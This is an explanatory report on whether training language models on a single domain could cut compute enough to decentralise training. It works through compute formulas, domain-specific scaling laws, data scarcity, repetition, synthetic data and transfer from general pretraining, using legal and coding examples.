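# Whether training AI on single domains could cut compute enough to decentralise model training

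## What single-domain training is and what a training run costs

An AI language model is a large mathematical function that predicts text. It contains parameters, adjustable numbers that now run into the billions or trillions. A developer trains the model by running it over large amounts of text and changing the parameters slightly each time to make its predictions more accurate. The text is split into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The developers of the best-known models (Claude, GPT, Gemini) use text from every field they can get, which produces a general model that can draft a contract, write software and explain a chemical reaction.

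A specialised model serves one field, such as law, medicine or protein structure. Its developer can train it from scratch on that field's data or train an existing general model further. People call both "single-domain training", which causes confusion because their costs differ enormously.

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large public database of training runs, estimates that xAI spent the equivalent of $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity to train its general-purpose model Grok 4. Very few organisations can afford that. The hope is that someone who only wants a legal model could avoid paying to train it on chemistry, and that many more people could then train models.

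That hope rests on three claims:

- A narrow domain needs less compute (less arithmetic) than a general one.
- The reduced job fits small machines, or machines scattered over the internet.
- Training therefore leaves the hands of a few firms.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A legal model may need broad training before it can reason about law. A small training run may still need chips joined by very fast cables. And thousands of hospitals and law firms could each train their own model and still depend on the few companies whose general models they started from.

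### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and usually costs the most. The developer starts with random parameters and trains the model to predict the next token in a very large corpus, often trillions of tokens. Developers measure progress by loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Continued pretraining applies the same process to an already trained model, called a base model, using text from the target domain, such as court opinions or clinical notes. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage in which the developer trains the model on worked examples or graded tasks. Training on graded tasks is called reinforcement learning, and Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer,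 describes it as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Anyone who wants to continue pretraining or fine-tune on their own machines needs a base model's parameters, so open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and train further, are very important for decentralised training.

### Counting the arithmetic

Two numbers are enough for a good estimate of what pretraining costs:

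C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Multiplying the parameter by a value and adding the result to a total takes two operations, and working out how to change the parameter takes about four more. The formula leaves out some work, such as relating distant parts of a long document to each other. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, N counts only the active ones.

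The formula has no term for subject matter, so training on a token of case law takes as much compute as training on a token of poetry. Training on a single domain saves compute only if it lets the developer use fewer tokens or a smaller model. If it allows both, the savings multiply, so cutting each tenfold cuts compute a hundredfold.

FLOP counts are easier to grasp as time on one machine. An H100, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used for training. A fair figure for a real run is 40% of that peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At that rate, a server with eight H100s does about 2.7×10²⁰ FLOP a day. Epoch AI's Grok 4 estimate uses rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour. At $2, renting the server costs $384 a day.

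Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2×10¹¹ = 1.2×10²¹ FLOP. That is four to five days on the server and about $1,700 in rental, which a university department could easily afford. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) does the same calculation for 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens and gets 6×10²² FLOP, or a little over seven months on the server. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take the server ten years. Training a model with 17 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens would need about that much compute, and Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-v2 did too. The largest publicly known training run is still Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

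| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one eight-H100 server | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 1.2×10²¹ | 4 to 5 days | $1,700 |
| 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6×10²² | 7 months | $85,000 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0×10²⁴ | 10 years | $1.4 million |
| Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ | 5,000 years | $710 million |

The last row doesn't match the $490 million above because of the assumed speed. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or about 3,500 years on this server, which implies that the chips ran faster than the 40% assumed here. That estimate is uncertain because it relies on public statements from xAI that are often vague. Thousands of years is the right order of magnitude, but the data don't support a more precise figure.

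Developers avoid waiting thousands of years by using many servers at once. A thousand such servers would finish a 10²⁴ run in under four days if they could work together without loss of efficiency. Training Grok 4 in a hundred days at the table's speed would take about 18,500 servers, or nearly 150,000 chips. A large model would not fit in the memory of one server during training, so its developer has to split it across many, and the chips have to exchange results constantly. Developers have therefore put the chips in one building with specialised cabling, and few firms can afford such a building.

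### How firm the top of the ladder is

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models (the most capable ones at any given time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the gap between a $1,700 run and the frontier widens every year. But developers mostly keep their figures secret, and a disclosure in December 2026 suggests that outsiders had overestimated at least one developer's compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took much less. Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. A reply in the same thread points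 out that the company's very largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still take a thousand years on the eight-chip server, so this does not bring the frontier within reach of a law firm. It does change what the specialised model is competing with. McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for general models as well as narrow ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan goes further and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. The cost of the final run is therefore a poor guide to the cost of becoming a frontier developer. Similarly,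 a specialist who budgets for one successful four-day run will probably pay for several failed ones first.

Counting only the last stage of training also gives a misleadingly small number. Epoch AI estimates that the smallest of Meta's Llama 3 models, which has 8 billion parameters, took 7.2×10²³ FLOP to train, or about seven years on the server. If a firm downloads that model and continues pretraining on 10 billion tokens of text from its own field, the formula gives 4.8×10²⁰ FLOP, or less than two days on the server. The firm gets a specialised model for under $1,000 of rented time, but Meta did more than 99.9% of the computation. The training is cheap for the firm, but it is almost no evidence that a narrow field needs little compute, because the base model already contains all the general training.

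### Three ways of spreading training out

"Decentralised training" can describe quite different arrangements, and they have different political effects.

**Separate development** means that many parties each train their own model on machines they own or rent. It requires no unusual technology. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives two examples: a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the parameters, data and code. The Swiss project depended on a public body having supercomputers, not on limiting the model to a narrow subject.

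**A distributed run** is one training run spread over several sites under a single owner. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. Companies distribute runs mainly to get enough electricity. The largest runs already draw well over 100 megawatts, and a company that cannot get ten gigawatts in one place may be able to get one gigawatt in each of ten places. Distributed runs help the biggest firms keep growing, and Kryś and colleagues expect them to reinforce those firms' dominance.

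**A decentralised run** is a single training run spread over machines with different owners, usually over the internet. The standard example is INTELLECT-1, a model that the startup Prime Intellect trained on other people's hardware across several continents. Kryś and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which no central body coordinates the run, but they add that no training protocol has fully met it, so ownership of the machines is the more usable test.

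Policy writers often confuse distributed and decentralised runs because both use the same algorithms, which reduce how often the machines must exchange updates. Separate development needs none of those algorithms. A job that one server can finish in four days doesn't need a network, so if specialised models are that small, the natural result is many separate developers, each with a rented machine. A decentralised run is worth considering only when the job is too big for any one participant, which for a group with modest means is somewhere above 10²² or 10²³ FLOP.

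### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

Two groups push the idea, and they want different things.

Firms want control of the models they rely on. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told Fortune (2026) that he had seen many companies build industry-specific models by fine-tuning open ones on very particular data. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) lists Cisco, Reddit, the information company Thomson Reuters and the software company C3 AI among firms exploring the approach. One reason is that general models have not been trained on a firm's private material. C3 AI, for example, has an in-house programming system that does not appear in public training data. A model that was just given the relevant documents passed 11% of the company's coding tests. Frontier models with agents and tools passed around 60%, but took about two minutes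 per response.

The other part of the motive is to reduce dependence on a few providers. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for roughly 88% of US enterprises' use of AI through paid remote access. Its author works at Reflection, an AI developer, and argues for investment in open-weight models, so he is not neutral, but the worry is common.

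The builders of decentralised networks, chiefly Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research, have a larger ambition, which Kryś and colleagues describe as pooling enough donated or rented hardware to make collectively owned models that rival the leading commercial ones. Brukhman (2026) goes furthest, claiming in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* that a network of independent contributors is training frontier-scale models outside any corporate data centre and is closing the gap faster than the United States or China. Unlike the firms, which hope that narrow models will need little compute, the network builders want general models and hope to find enough compute to train them. Hardly anyone in either group defends the full argument that training on a narrow domain cuts compute enough to decentralise training.

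The law firm CMS gives a reason to doubt the firms in *Small but mighty* (2026), observing that models fine-tuned for a whole profession have often lost their lead to the next generation of larger general models. CMS is more hopeful about models tuned to a single firm, and cites two cases from the Financial Times. In one, a version of the open-weight model Kimi 2.6 fine-tuned for law matched a frontier model at an eleventh of the cost. In the other, a hedge fund trained a model on its own staff's working methods, and it made almost 30% fewer errors than frontier models, allegedly at a fourteenth of the cost. The hedge fund's advantage may last, since the data is private. The cost fractions are harder to use. CMS reads the eleventh as a share of training cost, but Kimi 2.6 has a trillion parameters, and the comparison is of little use without knowing whether the figure includes training the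 base model.

Epoch AI disagrees with the network builders, arguing that developers who train over the internet are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, even though such training is technically feasible at frontier scale. It finds that these runs are growing faster than frontier runs, which gives Brukhman some support, but they started at about a thousandth of the size. Kryś and colleagues add that algorithms that need less communication do not need less compute, and that the largest cloud companies can adopt any improvement the network builders make.

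Use of the world's AI compute is less concentrated than its ownership. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used under half of it at the end of 2025. It also finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned around 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. A firm that rents an eight-chip server to train its own model therefore has a fair chance of renting it from one of those five owners.

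## How much compute and data a model trained on one domain needs

The formula C ≈ 6ND gives the cost of a training run but not how good the resulting model will be. To predict that, developers use scaling laws, formulas that they fit to the results of many small runs and then extend to larger ones. The best-known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they trained to test it:

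L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again parameters and tokens. Researchers find the other five numbers by fitting.

- E is the floor. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) describes it as the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability that would remain for a model of unlimited size with unlimited data. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69 for general text, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026).
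- A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text.

A and B set how large the extra losses are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as the model and the corpus grow.

With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best balance is to increase parameters (N) and tokens (D) in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the compute formula C = 6ND gives C = 120N².

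All of this applies to general text. Whether a specialised model can be trained from scratch with little compute depends on how much the five fitted numbers change when the training text is all law or all medicine.

### What narrow text changes in the formula

Programming code is the narrow domain with the best measurements. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on public code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion tokens, and measured the loss on a private codebase. They obtained:

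L = 0.2193 + 534.4/N^0.4853 + 76.07/D^0.2983

Code was easier to predict than ordinary language at almost every scale, which Luo and colleagues attribute to strict syntax and stock phrases. A lower loss floor E doesn't reduce the compute needed to get within a given distance of that floor, because E doesn't depend on model size N or the amount of training data D. It only lowers the loss by the same amount at every budget. The floor is also hard to estimate, since a more flexible formula fitted the same 117 runs slightly better and put it at zero.

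The constants matter much more. With the data exponent above, halving B would let a developer reach the same data term with about a tenth of the tokens. Training on a domain that is only moderately easier to learn could therefore save a lot of compute.

The exponents could also change with the domain. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) cites earlier research in which the exponents depended strongly on the task, while the network's design mostly changed the constants. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calculates the data exponent from how fast the next word becomes more predictable as the context gets longer and how fast the correlation between words fades with distance. The calculation worked on a collection of simple stories and on Wikipedia text. If it also works on legal or medical text, a developer could estimate,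 before paying for any large run, how much scaling would improve a model trained on a given corpus.

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, compared 52 open-weight models and found that the data exponent on a set of programming exercises was 0.45 for a broad training mixture and 0.18 for the same mixture without code. Halving the data term takes about 4.7 times as much text at an exponent of 0.45, and about 47 times as much at 0.18. Because they mostly used models that other people had trained, they call their estimates associations, not causes. The result shows that a model needs much more data when its training mixture leaves out the target domain, but not that the target domain is enough by itself. Mathematical text raised the coding exponent by more than code did, which hints that a narrow skill can depend on others.

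Luo and colleagues also tested whether the 20-token rule holds in a narrow domain. They trained three more models with the same compute, 5.4×10²¹ FLOP each, or about 20 days on the eight-H100 server.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Code tokens | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.4 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.3 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.3 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 |

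For code, the best of the three models had about a third of the parameters that the general rule recommends but needed nearly three times the text. Its loss was only a little over 1% lower, so the 20-token rule still worked fairly well. Luo and colleagues suggest that code is so repetitive that training needs a huge amount of it to include anything new. Contracts are also repetitive and might behave the same way, but they were not part of this study.

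### How domain share and scale interact

Most developers train on mixtures of domains, and researchers have fitted scaling laws that include each domain's share. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters on seven domains in varying proportions, then checked their predictions on models of 3 and 7 billion. In the simpler version of their law, the shares change only the floor. In the fuller version, they also change A and B, which reduced the average error on the large language models from 1.39% to 1.30%. Letting the exponents vary too reduced it only to 1.21%, which the researchers judged not worth the extra complexity.

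The best mixture is the same for small and large models if the shares affect only the floor, but it changes with scale if they also affect A and B. In the team's models of images and text, for example, the best mixture under the fuller law had a bigger share of plain text for larger models.

Under both versions, the best mixture for a developer who cares about only one domain takes nearly all its tokens from that domain. This is an extrapolation, because every domain made up at least a tenth of every training mixture. That minimum share may also be why the exponents hardly changed here, while they changed a lot in the work of Hamidieh and colleagues, whose sample included models trained on no code.

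Two direct tests support the recommendation. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained models on German and English with about 60 billion tokens of German text, enough that they never had to repeat any. At every budget, loss on German fell as they used more German. Luo and colleagues repeated their 117 runs twice with ordinary language mixed into the code. At around a billion parameters, pure code gave the lowest loss on code, even though the mixtures contained the same number of code tokens and used extra compute to train on the ordinary language. Ordinary language did help very small models with little code, but Luo and colleagues extrapolated this result from a fitted curve to a size well below the smallest model they trained.

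So with plenty of domain text, and with loss on that text as the only goal, general text is a waste of compute. How much could leaving it out save? Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a theory that gives a rough idea. They treat text as a collection of skills, a few common and many rare. All domains share the common ones, such as grammar and basic logic, and each has rare ones of its own. Two things then determine the loss on a domain:

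- A model has room for a limited number of skills, and the domains compete for it. Raising a domain's share gives it more of the room.
- A model gets better at each skill as it sees more examples, so the loss also depends on how many tokens came from that domain.

Across 64 models with a billion parameters each, trained on 17 domains, this theory predicted losses with an average error of 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for the simpler law from Shukor and colleagues. Dai and Zheng also fitted the theory to models with 200 million parameters and used it to choose a data mixture for a model with 700 million. That mixture beat the one that had worked best at 200 million, which is further evidence that the best share for each domain changes with scale.

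The compute saved by training on one domain follows from Dai and Zheng's formula, though they do not calculate it. If a general model covers ten domains of equal weight and difficulty, and the shared skills take up none of its parameters, a specialised model could match it in one domain with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens, and so a hundredth of the compute. If the shared skills take up half of the general model's parameters, the specialised model needs 55% of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens, or about an eighteenth of the compute. Even that probably overstates the saving, because the theory assumes that the error on shared skills is negligible, while a legal model trained from scratch would have to learn grammar and logic from legal text alone.

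### When the text runs out

The mixture law from Shukor and colleagues assumes an unlimited supply of text in every domain, which they admit is unrealistic for scarce sources. In many fields, the amount of available text determines how large a training run can usefully be.

Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, built a legal corpus that shows the problem. They started with 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web pages, used a classifier to score each page from 0 to 5 for legal content, and kept those scoring above 3. That left 8.4 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, 8.4 billion tokens support a model of 420 million parameters:

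6 × 4.2×10⁸ × 8.4×10⁹ ≈ 2.1×10¹⁹ FLOP

The server would finish in about two hours and cost $30 to rent. The table compares this run with one on the whole Portuguese collection and one of 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the size of DeepSeek-v2's.

| Text | Parameters at 20 tokens each | Compute (FLOP) | Time on the server | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 billion tokens (legal pages) | 420 million | 2.1×10¹⁹ | 2 hours | $30 |
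| 58 billion tokens (all the Portuguese pages) | 2.9 billion | 1.0×10²¹ | 4 days | $1,400 |
| 1.8 trillion tokens | 91 billion | 10²⁴ | 10 years | $1.4 million |

Training on only the legal pages instead of all the pages cuts the text sevenfold and the compute almost fiftyfold, because the model shrinks along with the corpus. The compute is low partly because there was so little legal text, and the model is correspondingly weak. The calculation doesn't show that specialising is more efficient or that law is easier to learn than general Portuguese. Using 10²⁴ FLOP to train on law with the same ratio of text to model size would take about 1.8 trillion legal tokens, over 200 times what the filter found.

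The developer could train a larger model on the same 8.4 billion tokens, but that would shrink the model-size term in the scaling law and not the data term. In the formula for code, 8.4 billion tokens give a data term of 0.083 regardless of model size. By comparison, the 2.3-billion-parameter model trained on 341 billion tokens has a predicted loss only 0.043 above the formula's minimum, with both terms included. The constants would differ for legal text, but the amount of data would still limit how much a larger model could reduce the loss.

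If training on legal text required as much data as training on code, the shortage of legal text would be worse. The code formula puts the optimal amount of data for a 10²⁴ FLOP run at about 11 trillion tokens, although this extrapolates to more than 300 times the compute of any run used to fit it. Luo and colleagues think a lack of data explains why most well-known code models have 32 billion parameters or fewer. In their experiments, larger models kept improving.

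The size of a domain also depends on how strictly its pages are selected. The Portuguese collection contained far fewer medical and accounting pages than legal ones. To reach 8.4 billion tokens for each, Malaquias Junior and colleagues had to accept pages scoring above 1.4 for medicine and above 1.0 for accounting. A lower threshold provides more text for a larger training run, but much of it is only loosely related to the subject.

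### What repetition buys

The obvious remedy is to train on the same text more than once. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much this helps when the whole corpus is repeated. According to Sedova and colleagues' summary of the results, up to four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, gains remain worthwhile up to about 16 passes, and further passes stop helping at about 40.

Four passes over the legal corpus would therefore be worth nearly 34 billion tokens. That is enough to train a model of 1.7 billion parameters using 3.4×10²⁰ FLOP, which would take the server about 30 hours and cost $480. This is sixteen times the compute of the single-pass run, but less than a thousandth of 10²⁴ FLOP. Even forty passes would supply only 336 billion tokens, under a fifth of the 1.8 trillion, and the later passes would add almost nothing.

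Sedova and colleagues asked whether scarce text lasts longer in a mixture with plentiful general text. They trained more than 2,000 models of 101 to 805 million parameters. The scarce part was German, French, Swahili, mathematics, scientific papers or Wikipedia, mostly cut down to between 10 million and a billion tokens, and fresh English web text made up the rest. The number of passes r over the scarce text follows from its share h of the training tokens:

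r = h × D_total / D_target

Here D_total is the number of tokens in the whole run and D_target is the number of tokens in the scarce text, not counting repeats. With general text in the mixture, the best number of passes over the scarce text rose to between 15 and 20 as training went on, and higher for some very small corpora. The general text is always new, so it slows the memorisation that otherwise makes repetition harmful.

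To put this into a scaling law, Sedova and colleagues replace the token count with an effective amount of data:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + τ × D_target × (1 + ρ(r))

ρ(r) = r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))

General tokens count in full. Scarce tokens count τ times as much as general ones, and ρ(r) sets how much their repeats count. While r is small, ρ(r) is close to r − 1, so each extra pass is worth almost as much as the one before. As r grows, ρ(r) levels off at r₁, and further passes add nothing. The fitted values of r₁ and τ depend on the domain.

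The general text adds a lot of compute to training. With 50 million tokens of German, the model with 101 million parameters did best in German when German made up 9.5% of its training text. The model with 539 million parameters did best when German made up only 1.9% and the rest was English.

By the same reasoning, twenty passes over the legal corpus's 8.4 billion tokens, at a tenth of the mixture, would fit a run of about 1.7 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that run would train a model of 84 billion parameters and take nearly 10²⁴ FLOP. So a small legal corpus might be useful in a very large run after all, but nine-tenths of that run would be general training, and it would take nine years on the server instead of two hours. This goes far beyond the evidence, since all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the best number of passes fell as they got bigger. The scaling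 law also did poorly when Sedova and colleagues used it to choose mixtures for a model larger than those they had fitted it to. Compared with the best mixture they found, its choices wasted a median of 24% of the training tokens for mathematics and 58% for German.

New text helped more than repeating existing text, however much or how carefully it was repeated. The model with 539 million parameters and 50 million German tokens averaged 38.8% on a set of German tests, and the model with 101 million parameters and a billion German tokens averaged 38.6%. A full run takes about 600 chip-hours for the larger model and 40 for the smaller, so twenty times as much German text made up for a fifteenfold difference in chip-hours. This could help an organisation with unusual archives and little money more than a firm with plenty of money and a small archive.

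Loosening the filter can also work better than repeating the same text. In a separate experiment, Sedova and colleagues sorted web text by quality and trained models on different slices. After 30 billion training tokens, the model trained on the top 1% (26 million tokens) had a loss of 2.80, while one trained on a broader, slightly lower-quality slice had a loss of 2.33. The broader slice's advantage disappeared when every slice had ten times as much text. It may therefore be sensible to accept more loosely related pages when the corpus is small, as Malaquias Junior and colleagues did for accounting, but a developer with a large corpus can filter more strictly.

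### Writing new text with a model

A developer who has run out of real text can have an existing model write more. Sedova and colleagues mention two ways of doing this as alternatives to training on the same text repeatedly. Gunasekar and colleagues (2023) trained on synthetic text in the style of textbooks, and Maini and colleagues (2024) had a model rephrase web pages.

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on it takes, because generation doesn't update the model's parameters. If the generating model has M parameters and the new model has N, generating the text takes M/(3N) times as much compute as training on it once. A generating model the same size as the new one adds a third to the training compute, but a much larger one can use more compute than the training itself. If the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model generated another 8.4 billion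 tokens of legal text, it would use 1.3×10²⁰ FLOP, or six times the compute of training the 420-million-parameter model on them, though this would take only half a day on the server. Generating the full 1.8 trillion tokens would take about 107 days and cost $41,000, compared with $1.4 million for training on them. Actual times and costs would be higher, since chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text than when they train.

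The main obstacle to using generated text is making it informative and accurate, rather than compute. The model that writes it can draw only on its own training and the documents the developer gives it. Rephrasing a judgment twenty times may teach a model to recognise the same rule in different words, which plain repetition does badly, but it adds no new case law. If the writing model invents a plausible precedent, false case law enters the corpus. A developer can run generated code and discard whatever fails, but checking a generated legal opinion takes a lawyer, and at 1.8 trillion tokens lawyers could check only a tiny sample.

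Synthetic text also depends on a general model, which training from scratch was supposed to avoid. Training that Llama model took Meta over 30,000 times the compute of the two-hour legal run. A developer who already has such a model might do better to train it further on the 8.4 billion real tokens than to use it to generate training text for a smaller one.

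## Why a narrow skill may need broad training

Loss is an average over every token in the test text. Luo and colleagues found that, by this measure, a developer with plenty of code should train a coding model on code alone. But the average may not show whether a model has learned a particular hard skill, such as working out which of two conflicting statutes applies. A model may be able to learn some hard skills only after it has learned simpler ones, and it may not learn those simpler skills well from the domain's own text. In that case, a developer who left out general text to save compute would end up with a model that lacks the hard skill.

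Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) noticed that the best models at mathematics and coding also know about Roman history and home cooking. For *On the creation of narrow AI*, they built an artificial task to test when a developer could train a model without that other knowledge.

### The parity experiment

The task is to say whether certain positions in a list of ones and zeros contain an odd or an even number of ones. The network has to work out which positions count from examples labelled with the right answer. Extra digits at the front select which rule applies.

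A small version has six digits and two switches. Rule A counts the first and fourth digits, and rule B counts the second and sixth. With both switches on, all four digits count. For the string 1 0 1 1 0 1, the answers are:

| Switches on | Positions that count | Digits there | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | even |
| B | 2, 6 | 0, 1 | odd |
| A and B | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | odd |

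The combined answer follows from the two simple ones, since an even and an odd number add up to an odd number. A network that has already learned rules A and B only has to combine two values, while one trained only on the combined problem has to find all four positions at once. Finding some of them doesn't improve its accuracy, because a guess based on even three of the four is right half the time, no better than chance.

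The real experiment used 64 digits and four simple rules of four positions each, so the combined problem depended on 16 positions. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), 40 times for each set of training data:

- When the data contained the four simple tasks and the combined task in equal parts, 27 of the 40 networks learned the combined task within two billion examples. Those that succeeded typically needed fewer than 200 million.
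- When the data contained only the combined task, none of the 40 learned it within two billion examples.

Only a fifth of the examples in the mixture were of the combined task, so the networks that learned it saw far fewer examples of it than the networks that failed.

The first layer probably works out the simple answers and the second layer combines them. Networks with one hidden layer did worse on the same mixture, with 19 of 40 succeeding, and they took longer. Widening that layer to match the two-layer network's parameter count didn't help. But even the one-layer networks learned faster from the mixture than two-layer networks did from the combined task alone, so the simple tasks must also help in some other way.

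Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. Parity is close to a worst case, because knowing only part of the rule doesn't help at all. Partial knowledge does help with most real skills, so a model that knows half the rules of evidence will do better than one that knows none. Michaud and colleagues also point out that in many domains, developers already train specialised models on that domain's data alone. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need training on a broad collection of text.

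The extra data in the experiment was also less general than web text, because every simple task was a component of the hard one. The result therefore supports including a skill's prerequisites, which for law might be grammar, arithmetic and how people ordinarily behave, but not unrelated material such as recipes. Court judgments probably teach some of these prerequisites, since they describe everyday events and include calculations of damages. But nobody can list all the prerequisites of legal reasoning in advance, and general text is an easy way to cover the ones a developer would forget.

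### Do language models learn in this order?

There is some evidence that real language models also learn simple skills before the skills built from them. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through up to the first trillion tokens of pretraining. They used 91 small tasks, 38 of which chained simpler ones together, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. The models mostly learned a chained task after its components. They learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order, even though one model was trained mainly on code and another mainly on ordinary language.

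This is weaker evidence than the parity experiment. Liu and colleagues observed the order in which skills appeared but didn't remove the simple skills from the training text to see whether the harder ones would still appear. Their task design also partly guarantees the result, since a model that can turn "run" into "RUNNING" can almost certainly do each step separately.

In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), small language models sometimes performed each step of a synthetic task reliably but struggled to choose the right steps and move between them. A developer who adds basic material to a legal corpus could similarly still end up with a model that knows the basics but can't combine them.

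### How much domain data general training is worth

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, put a number on the value of general training. Working at OpenAI, they trained some models only on Python code and pretrained others on ordinary text before fine-tuning them on Python. For each fine-tuned model, they estimated how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this the effective data transferred:

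D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from ordinary text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

In the paper's example, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and pretraining was worth about a thousand times as much Python. The formula gives about 470 times, so it is only a rough guide. With ten times as much Python, the multiplier falls to less than a sixth. A model ten times larger gets about 2.4 times as much effective data from pretraining, roughly the same gain as from a hundredfold increase in Python.

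General training therefore helps most where domain text is scarce. By the formula, pretraining a 420-million-parameter model, the size that suited the Portuguese legal corpus, is worth as much as the domain data when that data reaches about 1.6 billion characters, or some 400 million tokens. The legal corpus was about twenty times that size. This estimate extrapolates from the formula, which Hernandez and colleagues fitted only to cases with little data. Legal Portuguese is also much closer to ordinary Portuguese than Python is to English. Still, a field with billions of tokens has less to gain from general pretraining than one with a few million.

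The kind of general data matters too. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced half of the pretraining text with code in other programming languages, the formula gave nearly four times as much effective data for the 40-million-parameter example. They had expected a larger gain, and concluded that training entirely on the target domain is better when there is enough data.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula, in which general pretraining can only help up to a point:

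L = (G + A × p^−α) × f^−β + E

Here p is the number of general tokens plus one, f is the amount of domain data and E is the loss floor. The exponents are separate from those of Hernandez and colleagues. As p grows, the A term shrinks towards zero but G stays, and only more domain data reduces its contribution to the loss. General pretraining can therefore multiply the value of the domain data by at most (1 + A/G)^(1/β), so broad training adds little if G is large compared with A.

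The base model may not need to cover every field. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applied the Hernandez formula to models pretrained on heart recordings and fine-tuned on six related tasks. Pretraining saved the most data on tasks close to the original one, interpreting adult electrocardiograms, and transferred less well to detecting structural heart disease. It saved relatively more data for smaller models, the opposite of the Python result. A shared cardiology base model could serve many hospitals without being trained on law or poetry, though each hospital would still depend on whoever trained it.

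### When pretraining gets in the way

General pretraining can also do harm. Hernandez and colleagues found that, with more than about 100 million characters of Python, million-parameter models did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained first. The small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as models of that size could use well. The researchers called this ossification, as if the parameters had hardened. They didn't try to fix it by adjusting the training settings, and they warned that large models might behave differently.

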